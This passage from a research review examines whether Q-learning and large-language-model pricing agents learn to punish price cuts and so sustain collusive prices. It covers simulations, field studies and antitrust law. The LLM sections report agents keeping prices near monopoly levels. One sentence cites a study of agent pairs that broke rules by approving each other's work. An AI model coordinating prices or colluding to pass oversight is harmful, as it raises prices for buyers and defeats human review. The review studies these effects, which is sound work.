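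Cooperation fell with longer memory as the algorithms learned different strategies. At $R=40$ and $\delta=0.95$, 18% of the algorithms with a one-round memory always cooperated and 19% played win-stay, lose-shift. With a two-round memory, these shares were about 1.5% and 1%, while the share playing win-shift, lose-shift or one of its longer versions rose from 9% to 32%. The two-round version cooperates only after two rounds of mutual defection, so two algorithms that play it cooperate in one round out of three, rather than one out of two as with the original. Kasberger and colleagues had thought such longer cycles possible.

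With 1,000 visits per cell, longer memory raised cooperation where cooperation was most profitable, to more than 90% in three treatments. At $R=48$ and $\delta=0.75$, longer memory eliminated cooperation.

In the game with $R=32$, a punishment of one or two rounds can never deter defection, but three rounds are enough if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.925. At $\delta=0.95$ with heavy exploration, cooperation stayed at 8% when the algorithms remembered one or two rounds and rose to 19% when they remembered three. At $\delta=0.90$, where three rounds are too few, cooperation stayed at zero. One would expect this pattern if some algorithms had learned the three-round punishment, but the published strategy frequencies for longer memories cover only the lighter exploration, so they can't confirm it.

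At the higher rewards, one round of punishment already deters defection, so the wider choice of punishments doesn't explain why longer memory helped there. Longer training might explain it, since exploration lasts four times as long with two rounds of memory as with one, and sixteen times as long with three. Algorithms with longer memories visit each cell as often as those with shorter ones, but they have more experience of the game overall.

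Compared with one round of memory, two rounds increased cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points and three rounds by only 0.2, over all 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that memory matters much less than the reward and the discount factor. This seems right on average, but the average hides large effects in opposite directions. They also compare only algorithms with at least one round of memory, so they don't test the effect of going from no memory to some.

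They stop at three rounds because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of memory. A neural network could handle longer histories, since what it learns from one history also changes its estimates for similar ones. Kasberger and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Hettich in which neural networks produced outcomes comparable to the 2020 pricing study's. That result doesn't show the effect of longer memory, because it concerns how an algorithm stores its estimates.

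### What finer price grids show

A finer price grid also enlarges the table, without adding any memory. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms on each of four grids, always for two million periods. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues had found a much smaller decline, with a profit gain of about 70% for both 50 and 100 prices.

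Part of the difference arises because the collusion index measures prices rather than profits. The table converts the index to a profit gain, assuming that both firms charge the same steady price.

| Prices | Cells | Training periods per cell in the audit | Collusion index in the audit | Equivalent profit gain | Profit gain in the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 | 84% | 85% |
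| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 | 50% | 71% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 | 37% | 70% |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 36% | not tested |

The remaining gap probably comes from how long the agents trained. With 200 prices, two million periods are too few to visit most of the cells even once. Calvano and colleagues set no such limit and trained their algorithms until the strategies were stable. Those algorithms also made few random visits to each cell on the finer grids, but could keep correcting their estimates after exploration had faded.

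The audit's agents seem to have learned very little on the finest grids. With 100 and 200 prices, the index hardly varied between pairs (standard deviation below 0.003). An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random from the permitted range. The starting table in the 2020 study ranks this price highest. If the audit used the same starting values, its agents ended up charging roughly the price they had ranked highest at the start.

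Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the decline in prices on finer grids as support for their account, because a larger table spreads the same exploration over more states, which should weaken coordination. The decline shows that exploring each state less lowers prices in this market, but it doesn't show that well-trained agents would charge less on a fine grid. The agents' prices on the finest grids are above the competitive level, but they are weak evidence of coordination.

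Large tables don't necessarily prevent punishment either. Calvano and colleagues found that a forced price cut was unprofitable in 99% of sessions with 100 prices and a one-period memory. The figure was only 44% with 15 prices and a two-period memory, even though that table is smaller.

### What an algorithm needs to remember

The longer memories discussed so far recorded both firms' prices, but the algorithms that learned to punish themselves in Courthoud's experiment remembered only their own last price. The market allowed five prices, and the products were much closer substitutes than in the standard test, which made undercutting more tempting. Prices still ended up high, although each algorithm's table had just 25 cells.

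Self-punishment can last because the low profits that follow a price cut reduce the algorithm's estimate of the value of cutting. The algorithm would have to explore twice in a row to discover that it should return to the high price immediately, and this rarely happens late in training.

This kind of memory discourages the algorithm from cutting its own price but does not deter its rival, which can undercut without provoking a direct response. Eschenbaum and co-authors also trained agents that remember only their own last price, to see how they behave with unfamiliar opponents. It is also unclear how much the memory contributed to the high prices in Courthoud's market. Finding out would require a comparison with memoryless algorithms in the same market.

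The state can also contain information unrelated to past prices. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination*, studied memoryless Q-learners that receive signals about each buyer. A new buyer arrives every period, and the most that buyer will pay is a whole number from 5 to 20. The signals range from revealing nothing about this number to revealing it exactly. With 200 possible prices for each signal, the Q-table grows from 200 cells when the signals reveal nothing to 3,200 when they are exact.

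More signals led to less collusion. When both firms had the same information, better information at first raised their total profit, because they could match prices to buyers more closely. Beyond a certain point, further improvements lowered profit because collusion weakened. The algorithms colluded more when signals indicated that buyers were willing to pay high prices.

A larger state therefore doesn't raise prices by itself. But the signals also let firms charge different buyers different prices, so the decline can't be attributed solely to algorithms learning less about each state. Xu and colleagues conclude that using data irrelevant to profits also weakens collusion. This is closer to the case of memory that algorithms fail to use, because irrelevant data enlarges the table without changing the market.

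### A cleaner test

A controlled test would compare Q-learners with memories of zero, one, two and three periods in the same market, using the same discount factor, learning rate and method of setting starting values. Exploration would fade more slowly for learners with longer memories, so that random choices reached each cell of the Q-table equally often at every memory length.

With 15 prices, this becomes impractical as memory gets longer. At 20 random visits per cell, the exploration rate would take about 1.6 million periods to fall to one in a thousand with a one-period memory, 360 million with two periods and 80 billion with three. With five prices, as in Courthoud's market, a three-period memory would take only about 50 million.

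Algorithms with longer memories would still train for longer, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. One control group could therefore be one-period algorithms that explore on the slower schedule of the two-period algorithms. Any difference between this group and ordinary one-period algorithms would come from the training time.

A second control group could also have a one-period memory, but each algorithm's state would include a random label with 25 possible values, drawn separately for each firm. With five prices, its table would be as large as a two-period algorithm's, but the label would contain no information. If the two-period algorithms charged more than this group, the size of the table could not explain the difference.

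Testing the step from no memory to one period of memory takes much less computation. With 15 prices, $\delta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, exploration without memory would fade within about 7,000 periods. The test should then apply the forced price cut and the best-reply calculation to every group, because higher prices would support Banchio and Mantegazza's reasoning only if punishment kept them high.

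## Whether learned punishment survives outside the training pair

Most experiments so far have tested algorithms against the partner they trained with. A firm that trains its software in a simulation and then uses it in a real market will face rivals that the software did not train against. If the software has learned to punish price cuts, it should be able to punish cuts by these rivals too. But two algorithms that train together may instead learn behavior that works only between the two of them.

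### Matching trained algorithms with strangers

Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving trained algorithms new partners. The algorithms kept learning but no longer explored at random. Their average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When the algorithms explored again, the gain returned to its original level.

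Algorithms can relearn without exploring because each one starts with estimates that it formed with a cooperative partner. A firm that earned 0.32 per period at a steady price of 1.78 estimates the value of its future profits at about 6.4, while a profit gain of 20% is worth only about 4.9. Every price it tries therefore turns out to be worth less than estimated, so it lowers its estimate for that price and moves on to another. Optimistic initialisation works in much the same way, and it can lead to high prices even when punishment is pointless. The recovery in profits therefore doesn't show that the new partners have learned to punish each other.

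Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the recovery also takes tens of thousands of periods, during which the firms sell at the prices their algorithms are trying out. If prices change once an hour, 10,000 periods take more than a year.

To test whether an algorithm's learned strategy works against a new opponent, researchers have to switch learning off. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) did this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, using a version of the standard test market with 20 prices. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 87%. They then matched algorithms from different sessions at the same cost level and started them from random prices. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the algorithms played.

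When the new rival's costs also differed from the training partner's, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. The breakdown was worst when the costs were the same or nearly the same, which suggests that the unfamiliar partner, rather than the unfamiliar market, caused it.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings of their own frozen agents, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both firms charge the same steady price, 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 22%, close to what Calvano and colleagues found just after re-matching.

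One possible reason is that the agents were used to different prices. An agent from a pair that settled at 1.78 may treat 1.85 as a deviation and start a price war. But when agents were matched with others whose pairs had settled on the same price, they did no better, with an index of 0.138.

This control is less decisive than it looks, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso average the long-run price over all 225 starting states. If two algorithms that did not train together both learned to charge 1.78 after a period in which both firms charged 1.78, they will stay at that price forever when they start there. The failures occur when they start in the other 224 states and have to return to that price. Two perfect grim-trigger players would score even lower on this measure, because they never return to high prices from those states.

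The collapse shows that the path back to high prices is specific to the pair, as the theory of short memories would predict, so it doesn't prove that the agents have no punishment strategy. Suppose one firm returns to 1.93 through the stages 1.47, 1.51 and 1.54, and starts again at 1.47 whenever the two prices don't match the stage it expects. Its new rival does the same but starts at 1.43. After a price cut, the firms charge 1.47 and 1.43. These prices don't match the stage either firm expects, so both start again, and the price war never ends. Yet each rule worked well with its original partner and would still make undercutting unprofitable.

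A more direct test would pair two algorithms trained with different partners, start them at a price both had learned to keep, and then force one to undercut. This would test separately whether an algorithm can punish an unfamiliar rival and whether it can resume cooperation afterwards.

### Algorithms that remember only their own price

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that the algorithms adapt too closely to the partner they trained with. For example, two of their pairs had settled on the same high price but went through quite different price wars after a forced cut. To prevent overfitting, the researchers trained algorithms that could see only their own last price, which reduced the number of states from 400 to 20.

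With this change, frozen algorithms did almost exactly as well against new opponents as against the ones they had trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, although profits were high only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. Profits fell when the algorithms kept learning in the new pairs, so the firms did better by leaving them frozen.

However, like Courthoud's algorithms, these can't respond to a rival's price cut. Once frozen, they charge the same sequence of prices whoever they face, which is why a new partner makes no difference. They keep the high price outside the training pair, but they don't deter a rival from undercutting it.

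### Training with many partners

Kasberger and colleagues put ten algorithms in a group and matched them at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each game ended at random, as in the experiments with people, and lasted 20 rounds on average at a discount factor of 0.95. The algorithms then changed partners. A habit that worked with only one partner would be of little use in such a group.

In the groups of ten, the algorithms cooperated much less than they had with a fixed partner. They cooperated less than 10% of the time in every treatment except the two with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. With a discount factor of 0.90 and a reward of 48, for example, cooperation fell below 10%, whereas fixed pairs had cooperated 66% of the time.

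When the algorithms cooperated, they mostly played grim trigger, which fixed pairs had hardly ever learned. The alternating rule without punishment, win-shift, lose-shift, disappeared. Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version in which the game restarted just as often but the partner stayed the same. The algorithms cooperated about as much as in the original experiment and used similar strategies, so the restarts alone don't explain the change. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may explain some of the change.

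Grim trigger probably did better with changing partners because a random defection does less damage when the punishment ends with the current game and both players then start afresh with someone else. Grim trigger also doesn't require players to have learned the same rule for when to forgive, so two strangers can use it.

These results are the best evidence that Q-learners can learn a punishment strategy that they keep using against new opponents. But the game has only two actions. In a pricing game, algorithms that had not trained together would also have to coordinate on which price to enforce.

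### More firms, random demand and entry

Even with familiar rivals, a real market is less predictable than the standard test. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time, let the algorithms train in the new conditions, and then forced a price cut. Calvano and colleagues give the results in their appendix:

| Market | Profit gain | Fall in rivals' prices after the cut | Cut is unprofitable | Length of punishment in periods |
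|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% | 13% | 94% | 6 |
| Three firms | 64% | 8% | 88% | 12 |
| Four firms | 56% | 8% | 90% | 18 |
| Two firms, largest demand shocks | 70% | 13% | 84% | 6 |
| Third firm enters and leaves, staying 1,000 periods on average | 58% | 0.6% | 43% | 10 |
| Third firm enters and leaves, staying 10,000 periods on average | 57% | 0.9% | 45% | 10 |

With three or four firms, rivals respond more mildly to a price cut at first but punish it for longer, so the cut is still usually unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues note that the algorithms' profits seem to fall more slowly as firms are added than profits do in experiments with people. Early laboratory studies rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later studies found levels comparable to the algorithms'.

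The demand shocks change how attractive buying nothing is to customers. They are independent across periods, and the firms set their prices before learning the size of the shock. If both firms charge 1.78, the largest shocks move each firm's profit from its usual 0.32 to either 0.25 or 0.36, so a bad period costs a firm almost as much as being undercut. This makes the value of each price harder to learn. But an algorithm can still see its rival's last price, so it doesn't confuse weak demand with a price cut. This may be why the punishments hardly changed.

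Entry and exit weakened the punishments far more. The rivals barely lowered their prices after a cut, and more than half of the cuts were profitable. Each market structure is in place only half of the time on average, so the algorithms get less practice with it. They also have to relearn how to coordinate whenever the third firm arrives or leaves. The size of the table can't be the main reason, because it has about 54,000 cells, only slightly more than the table for three permanent firms.

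The firms still earned more than half of the extra monopoly profit. As with a two-period memory, many of the high prices therefore can't have depended on punishment.

A harder case is a lasting change in one firm's costs or demand that its rival can't observe. If the firm then cuts its price, the rival doesn't know whether the firm is cheating or responding to the change. Calvano and colleagues had not tested such shocks in 2020, and they warned that this uncertainty could make collusion harder to sustain.

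*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021) studies a related problem in a market adapted from Green and Porter's, where firms can't see each other's output. Given enough time, Q-learners still learned to collude. Low prices set off price wars whether a firm had cheated or demand had been weak, and these wars were harsh at first and then faded. The algorithms therefore learned to punish deviations they couldn't observe directly, but they did so with the partner they had trained with.

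Ballestero added random cost changes to Klein's market, in which firms take turns setting prices. The algorithms still earned more than the competitive profit. But as costs became less predictable, it became harder for them to settle on a steady price, and price wars became the dominant pattern.

### Petrol stations and online sellers

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, the researchers used adoption across each station's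 brand to predict whether the station itself had adopted.

Bertrand and colleagues summarise the result as showing that margins rose only where several competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. The 2020 working paper reports that in markets with two stations, the average margin did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

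Better forecasting or lower costs alone can't easily explain this pattern, since they should also benefit a single adopter. The delay is also consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn to coordinate. But the Q-learners in the simulations would have needed about 170 years of hourly price changes, so if the stations' software did learn to coordinate, it must have learned much faster or trained beforehand.

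The results don't show that punishment raised the margins. Coupling between memoryless algorithms also requires two learners, so it too would have an effect only when both stations adopted. A station's quick response to its rivals isn't evidence of a learned threat either, because the researchers used this response to identify adopters, and a simple rule to match the nearest competitor would also produce it. Such a rule could make undercutting unprofitable without any learning.

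Price records contain many price cuts and the responses to them, but not why a station cut its price or what its rival would have charged otherwise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out more generally that market data show how one particular group of algorithms behaves in normal play, which is not enough to identify the mechanism. In a simulation, a researcher can force a price cut, replace the partner or remove the algorithm's memory.

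For *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022), Musolff had better information about the pricing rules themselves, from a company that supplies repricing software to Amazon sellers. Many sellers use simple rules that undercut the competition. Some also raise their price from time to time, often at night, to encourage rivals to follow. Prices then fall step by step until the next increase, much as in Maskin and Tirole's price cycles. This shows that automated rules can push prices up in a real market, but people chose these rules rather than algorithms discovering them by trial and error.

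Neither study observes a learned punishment, and there appears to be no other field study that does.

### When people can use the algorithm

A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing a learned punishment outside its training pair. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave people access to a trained Q-learning algorithm whose punishment rule was already known. The 300 participants played in markets with two firms, no production costs and 60 simulated customers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no higher than 4. Each participant played five repeated games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

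The algorithm had learned a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. Two firms that charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A firm that undercuts to 3 earns 180, then 30 in the punishment round if it also charges 1. It would have earned 240 over the two rounds by keeping its price at 4, so undercutting is unprofitable at any discount factor above two thirds.

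A third of the participants set all prices themselves. Another third could let the algorithm set their prices at the start of each game, and were then bound by its choices until the game ended. The rest could ask for its recommendations and override them in any round. The algorithm did not learn during the experiment.

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the treatment. They adopted it more often when they could override it, but adoption declined over time in both groups. In the first game, prices were highest among participants who could hand over control. By the last game, prices were significantly higher among those who had no algorithm.

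Normann and colleagues attribute the decline in prices to participants who overrode the recommendations or undercut rivals that used the algorithm. Two copies of the algorithm would have kept charging 4, but in many markets the two firms didn't both use it. If 45% of participants adopt it independently, both firms use it in only about 20% of markets.

The algorithm's rule may also fit badly with tit-for-tat, which many people play in similar games. Suppose that a participant undercuts the algorithm once and from then on copies its last price:

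| Round | Participant charges | Algorithm charges | Participant earns | Algorithm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Rounds 2 to 4 then repeat for the rest of the game, and each side earns an average of 30 per round, a quarter of what it would earn if both charged 4. The participant tries to restore cooperation by raising the price to 4, but the algorithm returns to 4 only after both have charged 1. A participant could end the punishment in a single round by knowing this, but might otherwise reasonably conclude that the algorithm was useless and stop adopting it.

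## Language-model pricing agents, whose memory is the text they are given

Q-learners start with no information about markets and need over a million periods to learn how to respond to a price cut. Firms can now also use a large language model, a neural network trained to write using vast amounts of text, to set prices. That text includes textbook explanations of competition between a few firms, so the model can factor in the risk of a price war before any rival has cut its price.

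A language model's parameters stay fixed during the game, and nothing carries over between calls, so its only memory of earlier periods is the text it is given. Each period, the firm's software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a record of recent prices and profits, and usually some notes the model wrote the period before. The model replies with a price and new notes. The prompt serves as the model's state, as last period's prices do for a Q-learner.

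A longer history doesn't have to slow a language model's learning. With two firms and 15 prices, a Q-table that covered the last 100 periods would need $15^{200}$ rows. A language model needs only a longer prompt, because it already has a (partly random) rule for turning any text into a price.

### Two agents in the standard test market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model pricing agents in the standard test market for 300 periods. In the latest version of the study, from August 2026, each agent sees both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also keeps one file of plans and one of insights, and rewrites both every period. Each agent is instructed to maximise long-run profit. Its prompt doesn't include the demand formula, any suggestion to retaliate or the fact that the competitor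 is software.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions that differed in a few harmless-looking phrases, and ran each 21 times. The first repeated that profit was the main goal. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but profits were much higher with the first version. They came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes went above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%.

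These agents ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79. The profit gain was only about 43%, whereas two firms that both charged a steady 1.79 would have a gain of about 89%, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, periods or firms. The GPT-5.2 result makes it unlikely that the high prices came only from GPT-4's limitations, though OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models.

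### Do the agents punish price cuts?

To see how the agents respond to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how a firm's price depends on both firms' prices in the period before. With the first set of instructions, the result was

$$p_t = c + 0.484\,p_{t-1} + 0.103\,r_{t-1},$$

where $p$ is the firm's own price, $r$ is its rival's, and $c$ is a constant for each firm and run. A firm tends to lower its price after its rival does, and the effect fades over several periods. With the second set of instructions, which led to lower prices, the response to the rival was much weaker (0.022). Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is stricter where prices are higher.

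But the response is very small. If a rival cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62, the equation predicts that the firm will charge about 0.016 less in the next period. The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiments charged 0.23 less after the same cut. The demand formula implies that making this cut once and then returning to 1.78 would be profitable, because the firm would gain about 0.03 immediately and lose less than 0.02 afterwards.

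An agent that lowers its price after a rival does may be maximising its immediate profit rather than punishing the rival. When a rival's price falls from 1.93 to 1.47, the most profitable one-period reply falls from 1.66 to 1.47. An agent that expected its rival's last price to continue and maximised only its immediate profit would respond about four times as strongly as these agents did. However, the estimates come from the modest price movements of normal play, and a deep, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response.

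Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans from all 42 GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences and found that 239, about one in 370, mentioned a price war, nearly always in terms of avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset the runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the agent charged 0.039 more on average than it had originally. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. They erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

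A written concern about price wars raises the price by 0.039, less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. This suggests a kind of deterrence that Q-learning lacks. A Q-learner lowers its estimate of a price cut's value only after trying one and earning less than that estimate. A language model can avoid cutting its price because it predicts retaliation, whether or not its rival would retaliate. High prices could then last as long as neither firm tries a price cut. This is close to the self-confirming equilibrium that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, except that the untested prediction may come from the model's training text rather than from outdated experience.

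### Four firms and four models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied competing firms that use different models. Four firms play for 200 periods with the same demand formula as before. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33, which gives each firm a profit of 0.08, and the monopoly price is 2.05, which gives each firm 0.20. Each agent sees the last 20 periods, along with a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each.

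The agents use the cheapest model from each of four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee ran eleven mixes of these models 20 times each. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods, and the last column shows the number of runs in which prices had almost stopped changing.

| Firms in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Stable runs (of 20) |
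|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
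| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit gain here doesn't always mean that the firms competed. When all four firms used GPT, prices in most runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31%, compared with 40% for markets with a single model, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one firm of each model was clearly less profitable than the single-model average. Profits tended to be higher than expected in markets that included Gemini, because it always opens at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and nearly stops changing its price after about 30 periods. However, the differences for individual two-model markets are not statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing several mixes.

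Lee also recorded how often a firm cut its price in the period after a rival newly undercut it. The last column shows how often the phrase "price war" appeared in each model's notes.

| Model | Cuts its price, periods 2–30 | Cuts its price, after period 30 | Notes mention "price war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 53% |

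In settled markets, firms usually did not respond to an undercut. Many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, which a firm has little reason to punish. But larger gaps also persisted. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms charged six cents less on average and earned considerably more. Lee describes this as price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and the others profit by charging slightly less. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given their first set of instructions with one given their second, the second agent also charged less than its rival and earned more.

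Comparing the models gives little support to the idea that punishment causes high prices. DeepSeek retaliated and mentioned price wars the most, yet prices in its own markets were much lower than in Claude's, where retaliation and mentions of price wars were both rarer, either in the settled phase or throughout. A comparison of only four models isn't strong evidence, and agents may write about price wars because they are in one.

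Some of the high prices can't have depended on punishment. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned about 0.03 per period. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54. Even in a permanent price war at the competitive level, it would have earned 0.08 per period, still more than at 3.00. The agents nevertheless wrote in their notes that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. As in Chica and colleagues' lock-in result, the price lasted because no firm tried a more profitable one.

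### Shortening, hiding and wiping the history

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents could read. They started with agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which see a period-by-period record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period. In the standard type of market, these agents charged about the monopoly price. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times.

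Shortening the record didn't lower prices. But hiding the rival's price cut the collusion index by roughly half, and replacing the record with a summary cut it by a similar amount. Doing both lowered it further. The index dropped to 0.13 when the agent also chose a probability for each price instead of a single price and revised its choice only every 50 periods. Choosing probabilities made no difference by itself.

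The agents' notes changed in the same way. Agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99% of their notes when they had a full record and could see the rival's prices, but in only 3 to 6% when they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. In the second case they wrote mostly about which prices had been profitable. This fits the idea that agents keep prices high because of how they expect a rival to respond. But results varied widely between runs, and hiding the rival's price also removes a number that an agent could copy.

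In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the rival's past prices from only one of two agents. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small enough for researchers to run themselves, and gave it the history of up to 100 past periods. In the standard test market, two fully informed agents settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one agent couldn't see the other's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above. Seeing the rival's price therefore mattered in two very different experiments. But both compare price levels, which don't show whether agents with less information also retaliate less.

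Agents can reach high prices even with a fairly short record. Lee's agents saw only 20 periods. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports prices above the competitive level from a small untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, that read its last 30 rounds. In that experiment, four copies of the model made identical choices until the researchers added randomness to its answers. With identical choices, no firm could have undercut the others alone, much as in self-play between Q-learners.

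A language model whose history has been wiped completely still has its training. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Experience then brought prices down over the first 30 periods or so. An authority that ordered firms to wipe their agents' memories might therefore raise prices, at least for a while.

Outside pricing, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to break the rules by approving each other's work. Wiping their memory ended the collusion, but partial memory often sustained it. Cahyono also tried a pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, but abandoned it because new agents did not compete by default.

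Both the notes and the price record matter, though the evidence on the notes comes from a market with a single firm. When Fish and colleagues erased GPT-4's plans and insights after every period, only six of 12 runs settled on the monopoly price, compared with all 12 when they left the notes alone. Erasing just one of the two files made almost no difference. In a market with rivals, erasing the notes could have opposite effects, because the agent would lose any plan to avoid a price war but might also fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

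### What carries over from Q-learning

The findings about the length of memory mostly don't carry over to language models, which have no table that grows with their memory. The length of a model's record seems to matter less than whether the record includes the rival's prices. Similarly, Conjeaud and colleagues found that collusion in Q-learning depended on how well an algorithm could observe its rival.

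Patience matters for both kinds of agent, but its effect on language models depends on how the prompt describes it. Keppo and colleagues stated a discount factor in the prompt. Two agents with a discount factor of zero charged the competitive price of 1.47, while two with 0.95 charged 1.80. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), though the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. Keppo and colleagues' result is some of the best evidence that language models keep prices high because of what they expect to happen later, but it doesn't show that those expectations are correct. In one of the study's runs, a patient agent charged 1.65 for a long time while its impatient rival charged 1.60.

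Unfamiliar rivals are less of an obstacle for language models than they were for the re-matched Q-learners. Language models don't train together for the game, so every rival is unfamiliar at first. Even so, some of Lee's markets with different models were as profitable as any with a single model. When Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with a smaller 14-billion-parameter one, prices still ended up 21% above the competitive level, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

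More competitors don't reliably prevent high prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three agents settled at 2.00, the monopoly price for three firms, and four agents settled at 1.63. Keppo and colleagues describe 1.63 as 11% above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two firms. It is about 23% above the competitive price for four firms, which is 1.33.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices low, at 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent can't read each other's signals. But these games lasted at most 1,000 periods, far too few for a Q-learner to learn much about a new opponent, so the low prices may result more from its slow learning than from any incompatibility.

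The main criticism of the Q-learning experiments is that high prices and an apparent response to price cuts don't prove deterrence. This criticism applies even more strongly to language models. Nobody can compute the best reply to a language model by checking every state, because its state includes 100 periods of prices and free text. A researcher could instead let another algorithm learn to exploit it, as Courthoud did with Q-learners. The impulse-response test is easier to adapt, since Fish and colleagues have shown how to reset a run and replay it from any period. Because the model's answers are partly random, the researcher would need to replay a period many times, with and without a forced price cut, and compare the firm's later profits.

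## Whether regulators should look for learned punishment

Under current American law, two firms whose algorithms separately learned to punish price cuts would probably have done nothing illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts now read this as a ban on agreements. Harrington says judges look for a "meeting of minds" and almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. There is no meeting of minds between managers who each bought pricing software without expecting it to collude, and Harrington doubts that a court would find one between the programs. European law targets "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Brambilla (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* that this leaves a gap for algorithms that learn to coordinate prices without human input.

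Courts settled on this rule partly because they can't see a manager's pricing strategy and lack a workable remedy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) recounts Judge Breyer's 1988 point that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Harrington replies that software is different, because an investigator can examine the strategy itself. The investigator would have something definite to look for if learned punishment keeps prices high, but if prices are high for other reasons, a ban on punishment could leave many of them in place.

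### Shared data is a different problem

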